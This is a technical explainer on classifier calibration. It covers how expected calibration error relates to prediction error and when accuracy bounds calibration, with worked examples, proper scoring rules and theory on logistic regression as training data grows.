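# Prediction error and calibration error: whether they fall together as training data grows, and when accuracy is a poor guide to calibration

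## What prediction error and calibration error measure

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email. Most modern classifiers also give each class a probability. Prediction error is the share of cases in which the classifier picks the wrong class. Calibration error is the gap between the probabilities it gives its picks and how often those picks are right.

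Prediction error and calibration error both matter when someone acts on a model's output. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hospital that uses a network for diagnosis and passes the case to a doctor when the network's confidence is low. The hospital needs the network to be usually right. It also needs diagnoses given 95% confidence to be right about 95% of the time, because otherwise it has no sound way to choose the confidence below which a doctor takes the case.

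### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Accuracy is the share of test cases that the classifier gets right, and prediction error is one minus accuracy. Test cases are examples not used in training.

Confidence is the largest probability a neural network assigns to any class, and that class is its answer. To get the probabilities, the network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. With $K$ classes, the confidence is at least $1/K$, so on a two-class task it ranges from 0.5 to 1.

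A classifier is perfectly calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy at every level of confidence. If it makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1},$$

where $Y$ is the true class, $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The condition concerns groups of predictions. One wrong answer at confidence 0.8 settles nothing, because a fifth of such answers ought to be wrong. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) offers an equivalent way to think about it for yes-or-no outcomes. Take a record of forecasts and outcomes, and replace every real outcome with the flip of a coin weighted by the forecast. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when the swap leaves the joint distribution of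 forecasts and outcomes unchanged.

Confidence above accuracy is overconfidence, and confidence below accuracy is underconfidence. The same classifier can be overconfident in one range and underconfident in another.

A stricter version of calibration covers every probability the classifier gives, including those for the classes it did not choose. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives an example of what is missed when only the confidence in the chosen class is checked. For the same image, two models give "no creature" the same probability, which is the highest in both cases, but divide the remainder differently between "person" and "animal". Their confidence is identical, but a self-driving car might have good reason to behave differently in the two cases. Most experiments still measure only the confidence in the chosen class, which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern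 Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) describes as the weaker but more practical condition.

Weather forecasters and statisticians usually give the probability of one event, rather than a confidence in the predicted outcome. A 30% forecast of rain is the same as a confidence of 0.7 in "no rain".

### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

No test set is large enough to check the condition at every exact value of $p$, so researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence may involve only a handful of cases.

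Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number and weights each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $M$ the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of predictions in bin $m$, and acc and conf the accuracy and average confidence in that bin.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 26 right.

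| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 (overconfident) | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 (underconfident) | 0.02 |
| All | 100 | 74 | 0.74 | | ECE = 0.08 |

Accuracy over all 100 predictions is 0.74 and mean confidence is 0.78, so the classifier looks only 0.04 overconfident. In this overall gap, the underconfidence in one bin offsets some of the overconfidence in the other (0.06 − 0.02). ECE is 0.08, twice as large, because it adds the absolute values of the gaps (0.06 + 0.02). Because it uses absolute values, ECE does not show whether a classifier is overconfident, underconfident or both.

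Errors of opposite sign still cancel within a bin. With one wide bin from 0.5 to 1, the same 100 predictions would have an ECE of 0.04. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) lists this as one of ECE's faults, because a badly calibrated model can in principle have an ECE near zero.

There is no agreed number of bins. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014), an early source for the formula, used ten, Guo and colleagues used 15 of equal width, and Minderer and colleagues used 100 with equal numbers of predictions in each. The choice changes the result, and the estimate is also biased. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) prefers to read the E in ECE as "estimated", as a reminder that the figure comes from a finite sample. ECE is still the usual measure. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), for example,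 lists its limitations but reports it because it is easy to interpret and earlier work used it.

### Why neither error determines the other

In an example from Pavlovic, seven of ten pictures show cats, two show dogs and one shows a toad. A program that answers "cat" every time, at confidence 0.7, is right seven times out of ten, so its ECE is zero and its prediction error is 0.3. On a task with ten equally common classes, a program that always names the same class at confidence 0.1 also has an ECE of zero, but its prediction error is 0.9.

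Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives the general reason. A forecaster who ignores the evidence and always states the base rate, the overall frequency of each class, puts every case into one group. The frequency within that group is the base rate, so the forecast is calibrated, but it doesn't help tell one case from another.

A model can also be accurate but poorly calibrated. If it is right every time but always reports a confidence of 0.6, its prediction error is zero and its ECE is 0.4. Simeone plots a less extreme case, in which the predicted probabilities separate the two classes well but are too close to 0.5.

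Temperature scaling, a standard correction for neural networks, can change a model's calibration error without changing its prediction error. It divides all of the model's logits by one positive number $T$, fitted on held-out data, before the softmax step. This doesn't change which logit is largest, so the model's answers and prediction error stay the same, but its confidence can change considerably. On a two-class task, $T = 2$ turns a confidence of 0.9 into 0.75. As $T$ grows, the confidence falls towards $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, and as $T$ shrinks towards zero, it rises towards 1. The same trained network can therefore have a range of calibration errors at a single prediction error.

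An ensemble, by contrast, averages the predicted probabilities of several separately trained models. The average can favour a different class from the one a given member would pick, so both prediction error and calibration error may change. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed ensembles of neural networks as a source of better probabilities and called calibration "an orthogonal concern to accuracy".

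Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, credit this observation to a 1983 paper by the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg. They also show that replacing all of a forecaster's probabilities with their average never increases the calibration error, whatever the outcomes, on ECE or any other calibration measure known before their own. In the worked example above, the average confidence is 0.78. Giving all 100 predictions that confidence cuts the ECE from 0.08 to 0.04, but it discards the information that the first 60 answers were more likely to be correct than the other 40.

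### Proper scoring rules

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that how to check weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not manipulate. His Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

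Suppose the true probability of rain is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$. The expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term is the randomness of the weather, which no forecaster can remove. The other term is zero only when $p = q$, so the forecaster does best by stating the true probability. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability scores at least as well, on average, as stating any other. It is strictly proper if every other probability scores worse on average.

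Log loss, the other common measure, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class. It grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If the chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21 and an expected log loss of 0.61 (using natural logarithms). An overconfident forecast of 0.9 raises them to 0.25 and 0.76.

Prediction error is a proper scoring rule, but *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that it is not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of one half the forecast falls. On a day with a 70% chance of rain, forecasts of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all predict rain and all have an expected error of 0.3. A classifier can therefore have the lowest possible prediction error and still give poor probabilities. The 0.3 that remains even when the true probability is known is the Bayes error.

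The Brier score and log loss each split into two parts, which *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) calls calibration error and refinement error. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible correction of the probabilities. It is low when the predictions separate cases with different outcomes.

The 100 predictions from before illustrate this split if the outcome being scored is whether each answer was right. Their Brier score is 0.194. Changing the two confidence levels to match the observed accuracies, 0.80 and 0.65, would lower it to 0.187. So 0.007 of the score is calibration error, which is smaller than the ECE because it is squared, and the other 0.187 is refinement error. If every prediction were instead given the average confidence of 0.78, the ECE would halve, but the Brier score would still be 0.194, because the calibration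 part would fall to 0.0016 and the refinement part would rise to 0.1924.

A better Brier score or log loss therefore doesn't prove better calibration, since the whole gain may come from refinement. Perfect calibration also doesn't guarantee a Brier score of zero. When the base rate is one half, a forecaster who always predicts one half is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25.

### The question of training data

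Prediction error and calibration error are logically independent, but there is good reason to expect both to fall as a classifier learns from more examples. Minderer and colleagues note that the usual training losses are proper scoring rules, so with unlimited data the model that minimizes them is perfectly calibrated. If the model is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, minimizing the loss also reduces prediction error to the Bayes error. Real training sets are finite, however, and this shared limit does not determine how the two errors change as data is added.

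In *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics*, Mohammadzadeh, Prachaseree and Lejeune (2022) trained several types of classifier to predict whether a simulated column under compression would stay stable, using training sets of 200 to 10,000 examples. Across all models and datasets, prediction error and ECE had a correlation of 0.516, on a scale where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. They concluded that the link was weak at most and that a low prediction error did not guarantee a low ECE. But when they looked at a single type of model, such as ensembles of ten neural networks, on one dataset, they found that more training data lowered both.

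This raises two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether adding training data also lowers a classifier's calibration error when it lowers the prediction error. The second is whether a low prediction error can replace a calibration check when choosing between classifiers.

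## How accuracy limits the size of calibration error

Accuracy appears in the formula for ECE, so it limits the values ECE can take, regardless of the model or how it was trained. The limit is tight for an accurate model that is overconfident and loose for an accurate model that is underconfident.

### The same confidence for every answer

Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence $q$. All its predictions fall into one bin, and the accuracy in that bin is the model's overall accuracy $a$, so

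$$\text{ECE} = |a - q|.$$

If the model's confidence $q$ stays at 0.9 while accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.8, ECE falls from 0.3 to 0.1. ECE reaches zero when accuracy is 0.9 and rises again if accuracy increases further.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, use this formula to argue that ECE is an unfair way to compare language models of different accuracy. If two models give every answer a confidence of 1, the more accurate one has the lower ECE, even though neither model's confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* lists the same problem among the limitations of ECE.

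Some real models come close to this case. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) measured the confidence that small image-and-text models stated in their answers, on clean and degraded images, and found that it was nearly constant. On clean images, where one model was 99% accurate, stated confidence was close to accuracy. ECE was roughly 0.02 to 0.12 in most conditions, but it rose to 0.650 in one low-light condition, mainly because accuracy fell sharply.

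### Limits that hold for any classifier

Most models vary their confidence, so their predictions spread over several bins. In each bin, take confidence minus accuracy and weight it by the bin's share of predictions. These signed gaps add up to $\bar{c} - a$, where $\bar{c}$ is the model's average confidence. ECE adds up the same gaps without their signs, and the result can't be smaller than the size of the signed total:

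$$\text{ECE} \ge |\bar{c} - a|.$$

In the worked example from the previous section, the lower limit is 0.04 and ECE is 0.08. The two are equal only when all the gaps have the same sign.

In *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019) rewrite the lower limit on calibration error in terms of right and wrong answers. Let $a$ be the accuracy, $e$ the prediction error, $o$ the average confidence on wrong answers, and $u$ the average shortfall from full confidence on right answers. Average confidence is then $oe + (1-u)a$, and subtracting $a$ leaves $oe - ua$. In a perfectly calibrated model, $oe$ and $ua$ must be equal. At 95% accuracy, for example, the average confidence on wrong answers must be 19 times the average shortfall on right ones, such as 0.76 and 0.04.

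There is an upper limit in the same terms. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) proves that ECE is at most the average distance between a prediction's confidence and its outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. That distance is the confidence itself for a wrong answer and the shortfall for a right one, so

$$|oe - ua| \;\le\; \text{ECE} \;\le\; oe + ua.$$

In the worked example, $oe$ is 0.192 and $ua$ is 0.152, so the ECE lies between 0.04 and 0.344. This range is wide, but its upper limit helps explain how an accurate model can have a large ECE. Confidence can't exceed 1, so wrong answers contribute at most $e$ to that limit. If a model has a prediction error of 5% and an ECE above 0.05, some of the excess must come from low confidence in correct answers.

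### Why high accuracy limits only overconfidence

When a model is overconfident in every bin, all the gaps have the same sign and ECE equals $\bar{c} - a$. Average confidence is at most 1, so

$$\text{ECE} = \bar{c} - a \;\le\; 1 - a = e.$$

An overconfident model's expected calibration error (ECE) can't exceed its prediction error. Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2022) prove this in *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods*. They conclude that high accuracy is usually enough for a low ECE, since neural networks tend to be overconfident.

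Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021) provide evidence on how often networks meet the condition. In *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement*, they divided the predictions of image classifiers into 100 bins. Confidence was at or above accuracy in 80 of the bins on ImageNet, 95 on CIFAR-100, 94 on STL-10 and 86 on CUB-200. These figures count bins, not predictions, so they don't show how much of the ECE came from the remaining bins.

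When a model is underconfident in every bin, ECE equals $a - \bar{c}$. With $K$ classes the highest class probability is at least $1/K$, so

$$\text{ECE} = a - \bar{c} \;\le\; a - \frac{1}{K}.$$

Panchenko and colleagues give the looser limit $a$, which is the right one when confidence isn't a class probability. For instance, a language model asked for its confidence as a percentage can answer zero.

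The table gives both limits in percentage points.

| Accuracy | Overconfident in every bin | Underconfident in every bin, 2 classes | Underconfident in every bin, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 80% | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| 95% | 5 | 45 | 85 |
| 99% | 1 | 49 | 89 |

As accuracy rises, the limit on calibration error falls for overconfident models and rises for underconfident ones. At 95% accuracy on a two-class task, the limit is 5 percentage points for overconfident models and 45 for underconfident ones.

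Temperature scaling can bring a single network close to either limit. As the temperature approaches zero, all predictions fall into one bin with confidence 1 and accuracy $a$, so ECE approaches the prediction error, $1 - a$. As the temperature grows, ECE approaches $a - 1/K$. Training alone can also push a neural network toward the first limit, because log loss keeps falling as confidence rises on training examples the network already classifies correctly.

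Accurate but underconfident models also occur in practice. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had language models answer each question 50 times. They took the most common answer as the prediction and its share of the 50 answers as the confidence. When models without post-training reasoned step by step through grade-school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality. Accuracy was therefore close to 100%, while confidence was well below that.

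### The two parts of the Brier score

Within its limits, ECE can still rise while a model improves by other measures. For example, the Brier score improves when its refinement part falls by more than its calibration part rises.

To derive the split, take all the answers with confidence $p$ and let $a_p$ be the share of them that are right. A right answer has a squared error of $(1-p)^2$ and a wrong one $p^2$, so the average for the group is

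$$a_p(1-p)^2 + (1-a_p)p^2 = (p - a_p)^2 + a_p(1-a_p).$$

This is the algebra of the rain forecast in the previous section, with observed accuracy in place of the true chance of rain. Averaging over all the answers gives

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p-a_p)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[a_p(1-a_p)\big]}_{\text{refinement error}}.$$

In this form, refinement error is the uncertainty left at each confidence level. It is largest when half the answers at that level are right, and zero when all or none are right.

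Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, traces the split to a 1963 paper by F. Sanders and further divides the second term, refinement error, into $a(1-a)$ minus the variance of $a_p$. Forecasters call this variance resolution. It is high when answers at some confidence levels are right much more often than answers at others. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derived the same split for every strictly proper scoring rule and any number of classes.

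ECE also can't exceed the square root of the calibration term, because an average of squares is at least the square of the average. The calibration term is part of the Brier score, so ECE can't exceed the square root of the whole Brier score either. In the worked example, the Brier score is 0.194, which gives a weak limit on ECE of 0.44.

The total score becomes more informative about calibration at very high accuracy. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) proves that, under mild conditions, the difference between the calibration term and an upper limit based on the total score vanishes as accuracy approaches 1. For the Brier score of right and wrong answers, this happens because refinement error is at most $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is accuracy, and this bound shrinks to zero as $a$ approaches 1. A model that is right 99% of the time but always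 reports a confidence of 0.6 has a Brier score of 0.162, of which the calibration term is 0.152.

At ordinary accuracies, total prediction error can fall while calibration gets worse. Suppose an early version of a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.75 and gets 70 right. A later version answers 60 of them with a confidence of 0.95, getting 54 right, and the other 40 with a confidence of 0.8, getting 26 right. The error rate falls from 30% to 20%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level, grows from 0.05 to 0.09.

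| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average confidence | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Calibration term | 0.0025 | 0.0105 |
| Refinement error | 0.2100 | 0.1450 |
| Brier score | 0.2125 | 0.1555 |

The later version makes a third fewer mistakes, but its ECE has nearly doubled. Its Brier score is still much better because refinement error fell by 0.065 while the calibration term rose by only 0.008. The two terms can also diverge during training. Berta and colleagues tracked the calibration and refinement parts of the log loss while training an image classifier and found that they reached their minimums at different times, so neither was at its minimum when the total loss was lowest.

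*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three confidence signals on the same 842 questions, about 28% of which the models had answered correctly. Behavioral consensus had a higher ECE (0.0704) than the confidence the models stated in words, but it also had about twice the resolution and the lowest Brier score of the three (0.1465). Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the overall accuracy, much like a base-rate forecast.

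### How much correlation the limit creates

For models that are overconfident in every bin, the formula for ECE can be rearranged as

$$\text{ECE} = e - (1 - \bar{c}).$$

The term in brackets is the distance between the model's ECE and its limit. This distance is the same for models with the same average confidence, so their ECE falls by one point for each point that prediction error falls. If the more accurate models are also more confident, ECE falls by less, and it rises if confidence grows faster than accuracy. In the example above, accuracy rose by 10 points and average confidence by 14, so ECE rose by 4.

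The strength of the correlation therefore depends on how far the models are below the limit. Models with an average confidence above 0.99 are within one point of it, so if their prediction errors differ by much more than a point, ECE has to follow prediction error almost exactly. Among models far below the limit, differences in confidence can weaken or reverse the correlation.

The limit can produce a sizeable correlation between prediction error and ECE even among models far below it, because it rules out a high ECE at a low prediction error. In a large hypothetical group of overconfident models, prediction errors are spread evenly between 0 and 30%. Each model's ECE is a random fraction of its limit, spread evenly from 0 to 1 and unrelated to accuracy. The correlation between prediction error and ECE is then $\sqrt{3/7}$, or about 0.65, which is higher than the 0.516 that Mohammadzadeh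 and colleagues found across their classifiers. A correlation of that size therefore does not prove that ECE is a larger or smaller fraction of the limit in more accurate models.

Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by imagining two models that differ only in how often they are right. Both models have an average confidence of 0.9 on right answers and 0.8 on wrong ones, and both are overconfident in every bin. At 60% accuracy, average confidence is 0.86 and ECE is 0.26. At 80% accuracy, they are 0.88 and 0.08. Yang and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.670 between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE in 40 real comparisons between a stronger and a weaker language model, so they recommend comparing models at matched accuracy.

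Among underconfident models, the built-in correlation has the opposite sign. The limit on their ECE, $a - 1/K$, rises with accuracy, so if each model's ECE is again a random fraction of its limit, more accurate models have higher ECE on average. In a group with both overconfident and underconfident models, the correlation can be positive, negative or zero, depending on the mix.

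## Why more training data lowers both errors in simple models

With more training examples, a classifier's predicted probabilities usually get closer to the true ones. Its confidence can then differ less from its accuracy, and it picks the less likely class less often. Calibration error and prediction error therefore have a common cause, although they respond to it differently. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, shows this most clearly because theory gives how much each error changes.

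### A limit that both errors share

On a two-class task, let $q$ be the true probability of class 1 for a given case and $p$ the probability the model gives. As in the rain example, the expected Brier score for that case is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The excess Brier score, meaning the score minus the best attainable one, is the average of the first term:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[(p-q)^2\big].$$

To connect $S$ to ECE, compare the model's confidence on one case with the true chance that its answer is right. If it picks class 1, these are $p$ and $q$. If it picks class 0, they are $1-p$ and $1-q$. The difference has size $|p-q|$ either way. Differences of opposite sign can cancel within a group of similar confidence, so on an unlimited test set ECE can't exceed the average of $|p-q|$. That average in turn can't exceed the root of the average square:

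$$\text{ECE} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}|p-q| \;\le\; \sqrt{S}.$$

Prediction error exceeds the Bayes error only through cases where the model picks the less likely class. Each such case raises the expected error by $|2q-1|$, which is twice the distance from $q$ to one half. In these cases $p$ and $q$ lie on opposite sides of one half, so that distance is at most $|p-q|$. Hence

$$\text{excess prediction error} \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}|p-q| \;\le\; 2\sqrt{S}.$$

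If more data reduces $S$ to a quarter, both limits halve, but the errors themselves need not fall. Suppose $q$ is 0.9 for half the cases and 0.3 for the other half. An early version of a model has learned only the base rate and gives every case 0.6. Its ECE is zero, its $S$ is 0.09, and its excess prediction error is 0.2 because it always predicts class 1. A later version gives the first half 1.0 and the second half 0.2. Its $S$ is 0.01 and its excess prediction error is zero, but its ECE has risen to 0.1, which equals the new limit.

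The same argument works for log loss, the usual training loss. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that the excess log loss $L$, measured in natural logarithms, is at least $2S$. ECE is therefore at most $\sqrt{L/2}$, and the excess prediction error is at most $\sqrt{2L}$.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved a related limit for a stricter requirement, that the probabilities be calibrated within each group of people, such as each race or gender. They showed that the average gap is at most

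$$4\sqrt{\frac{\text{excess loss}}{\kappa}},$$

where the excess is over the best predictor that also knows the group. The constant $\kappa$ is 1 for squared error and 2 for log loss in natural logarithms (their value of $2/\log 2$ fits logarithms to base 2). They also constructed tasks on which the excess squared loss falls at least as fast as $1/n$ with $n$ training examples, but no learning method can make the gap within groups shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. The square root is therefore unavoidable as a general guarantee.

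Using census data on 48,842 people, Liu and colleagues trained logistic regression to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. As they enlarged the training set, log loss fell, and so did the average difference between a group's outcome rate and the overall rate among people with the same score. When the groups were defined by race, this difference approached zero. The experiment supports the link between loss and calibration, but its learning curves show log loss, not prediction error.

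### Overconfidence when the model has the right form

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score $z$. It then converts the score to a probability with the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training adjusts the weights to minimize log loss.

In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that logistic regression is overconfident at every confidence level, even under favourable conditions. In their setting, the $d$ inputs are independent and normally distributed, the number of training examples $n$ is much larger than $d$, and the labels come from a logistic model with true weights $w_\star$. The model is trained without regularization, meaning there is no penalty on large weights.

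The proof starts from an exact formula. Take all the cases to which the trained model, with weights $\hat{w}$, gives a probability $p$. They share the same fitted score, $\sigma^{-1}(p)$, but their true scores differ. Because the inputs are normal, the true scores are normal too, and the gap between $p$ and the actual frequency of class 1 is

$$\Delta_p = p - \mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|w_\star\|}{\|\hat{w}\|}\cos\theta \cdot \sigma^{-1}(p) + \|w_\star\|\sin\theta \cdot Z\right)\right].$$

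Here $\theta$ is the angle between the true and fitted weights, $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a weight vector, and $Z$ is a standard normal variable. For $p$ above one half, a positive $\Delta_p$ means the model is overconfident.

The formula contains two sources of error. The fitted weights are too large, because chance patterns in the training labels make the classes look easier to separate than they are. They also point in a slightly wrong direction, so part of the fitted score is noise, and the true score is on average closer to zero than the fitted one. The wrong direction also makes the true scores vary around their average, and this variation moves the actual frequency further towards one half because the logistic curve flattens at high scores.

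For example, take 100 inputs, 10,000 examples and true weights of length 1. The approximations that Bai and colleagues derive for small $d/n$ then give fitted weights that are about 3% too long and point about 12 degrees away from the true direction. When the model gives a probability of 0.75, its score is 1.10, but the true score averages 1.04, which corresponds to a probability of 0.738. Variation in the true scores lowers the actual frequency to about 0.736, so the model is overconfident by about 1.4 percentage points.

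As $n$ and $d$ grow together, the length and angle settle at values that depend only on $d/n$ and on the length of the true weights. When $d/n$ is small, the gap is approximately

$$\Delta_p \approx C_p\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad C_p > 0 \text{ for } p > 0.5.$$

ECE is the average size of this gap over all predictions, so it also shrinks in proportion to $d/n$. Doubling the number of examples roughly halves it.

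This is faster than the bound of Liu and colleagues, which falls only as $\sqrt{d/n}$ for the same model. The difference arises because ECE measures the error left after averaging within each group, and most of the error on individual cases cancels in that average. In the example, the true score of a single case typically differs from its group's average by about 0.21, but the group's average differs from the fitted score by only 0.06.

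Bai and colleagues tested the theory in simulations with 100 inputs and $d/n$ at 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25 (10,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 400 examples). They ran each setting five times and computed the gap from the exact formula, which avoided test-set noise. The model was overconfident at all four ratios, and more overconfident at higher ones. The average curves nearly matched the theoretical ones, even though the theorem concerns an unlimited number of inputs and small ratios.

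The sign of the gap is less certain for a model with few inputs. If $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, classical statistics gives a random gap of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ that is about as likely to be negative as positive. Overconfidence of order $d/n$ remains but eventually becomes negligible compared with the random gap. The two are of the same order when $n = d^2$.

### Why prediction error falls at the same rate

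The rate at which prediction error falls follows from Bai and colleagues' result for the angle $\theta$, though they do not derive the rate themselves. The trained model and the best possible classifier disagree on a case when the fitted and true scores have opposite signs. With normally distributed inputs, this happens in a fraction $\theta/\pi$ of cases.

Most of these cases lie close to the boundary between the classes, where a wrong choice costs little. If the true score is $z$, picking the less likely class raises the chance of error by $|2\sigma(z)-1|$, which is about $|z|/2$ near the boundary. A smaller angle therefore reduces both the share of disagreements and their average cost. Integrating over the inputs gives, for small angles,

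$$\text{excess prediction error} \approx \frac{\|w_\star\|\,\theta^2}{4\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

Bai and colleagues find that $\theta^2$ is proportional to $d/n$ when $d/n$ is small, so the excess prediction error is also of order $d/n$. In the example with $n = 10{,}000$, the two classifiers disagree on about 7% of cases, but this disagreement adds only about half a percentage point to the prediction error.

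Both errors now depend on the same ratio. Prediction error falls towards the Bayes error and ECE falls towards zero:

$$e \approx e_{\text{Bayes}} + A\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad \text{ECE} \approx C\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \quad \text{ECE} \approx \frac{C}{A}\,(e - e_{\text{Bayes}}).$$

As the training set grows, the points for one task lie close to a straight line that reaches zero ECE at the Bayes error. For 100 inputs and true weights of length 1, the approximations give these values:

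| Training examples | $d/n$ | Prediction error | ECE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 33.5% | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 33.0% | 1.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.005 | 32.7% | 0.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 32.5% | 0 |

ECE falls by about two points for every point that prediction error falls. The two are almost perfectly correlated, but the final model is still wrong a third of the time even though it is perfectly calibrated. The excess Brier score limits both errors, but only loosely here. At 10,000 examples it is about 0.0022, which allows an ECE of up to 0.047 and an excess prediction error of up to 0.093. The actual values are about 0.010 and 0.005, respectively.

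The relationship between prediction error and calibration error changes with the task. If the true weights are three times as long, the labels are less random and the Bayes error is about 16%. A model with a prediction error of 20% on this easier task could still be far from calibrated, while a model with a prediction error of 33% on the first task is nearly as good as possible on both measures. The two errors are almost perfectly correlated within each task, but pooling the tasks can weaken or even reverse the correlation. This may be one reason Mohammadzadeh and colleagues found only a modest correlation across all their models and datasets.

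The two errors are also not always linearly related. In a model with few inputs, ECE falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ while excess prediction error falls as $1/n$, so ECE scales with the square root of the excess. Both errors fall on average as the training set grows, but once it is large, ECE can keep improving noticeably after prediction error has almost stopped falling.

### Underconfidence, regularization and recalibration

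Overconfidence is common in this theory but not inevitable. Bai and colleagues replaced the logistic function with other S-shaped curves, changed the loss to match and generated the labels from the same curve. The model is overconfident wherever the curve bends downwards above one half, as the logistic curve does throughout that range. They also constructed a curve that first bends upwards, and this produced underconfidence, but the effect was weak and appeared in the simulations only at probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

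Regularization changes the sign of the calibration error far more easily. The common L2 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss, which makes the weights smaller. In *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) calculated that, in a similar setting, increasing this penalty turns logistic regression from overconfident to underconfident.

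They also compared two ways of choosing the penalty strength, by lowest prediction error and by lowest log loss on validation data. The models had almost the same prediction error, but their calibration differed. Choosing by log loss usually made them less overconfident, and mildly underconfident when there were few examples per input. With many examples and noisy labels, choosing by prediction error gave better calibration.

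Clarté and colleagues also calculated the best possible result from a limited training set. A Bayesian classifier, which averages over all possible weights according to how well they explain the data, is perfectly calibrated in their setting at any ratio of examples to inputs. With ten examples per input and moderate noise, its prediction error was 0.173, compared with 0.174 for unregularized logistic regression. The Bayes error was 0.148. The two classifiers were almost equally accurate, but only the logistic one was overconfident, because it treats one estimate of the weights as certain. A model trained on limited data can therefore still be well calibrated.

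Platt scaling, which fits a multiplier and an offset to the model's scores on held-out data, can also remove the miscalibration after training. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (Li and Sur, 2025) shows that the angle between the true and fitted weights determines how strongly to pull the probabilities towards one half. It also proves that Platt scaling finds this correction when the held-out set is large enough and the labels follow a probit curve, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic curve. In a simulation with logistic labels, Platt scaling approached the same correction even though the model had only 1,000 training examples for 2,000 inputs.

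When the curve is symmetric, the ideal offset is zero, and Platt scaling works like temperature scaling. Rescaling the score can then remove the calibration error but leave the excess prediction error, because it does not improve the direction of the weights. The linear relationship between the two errors applies to training without this rescaling.

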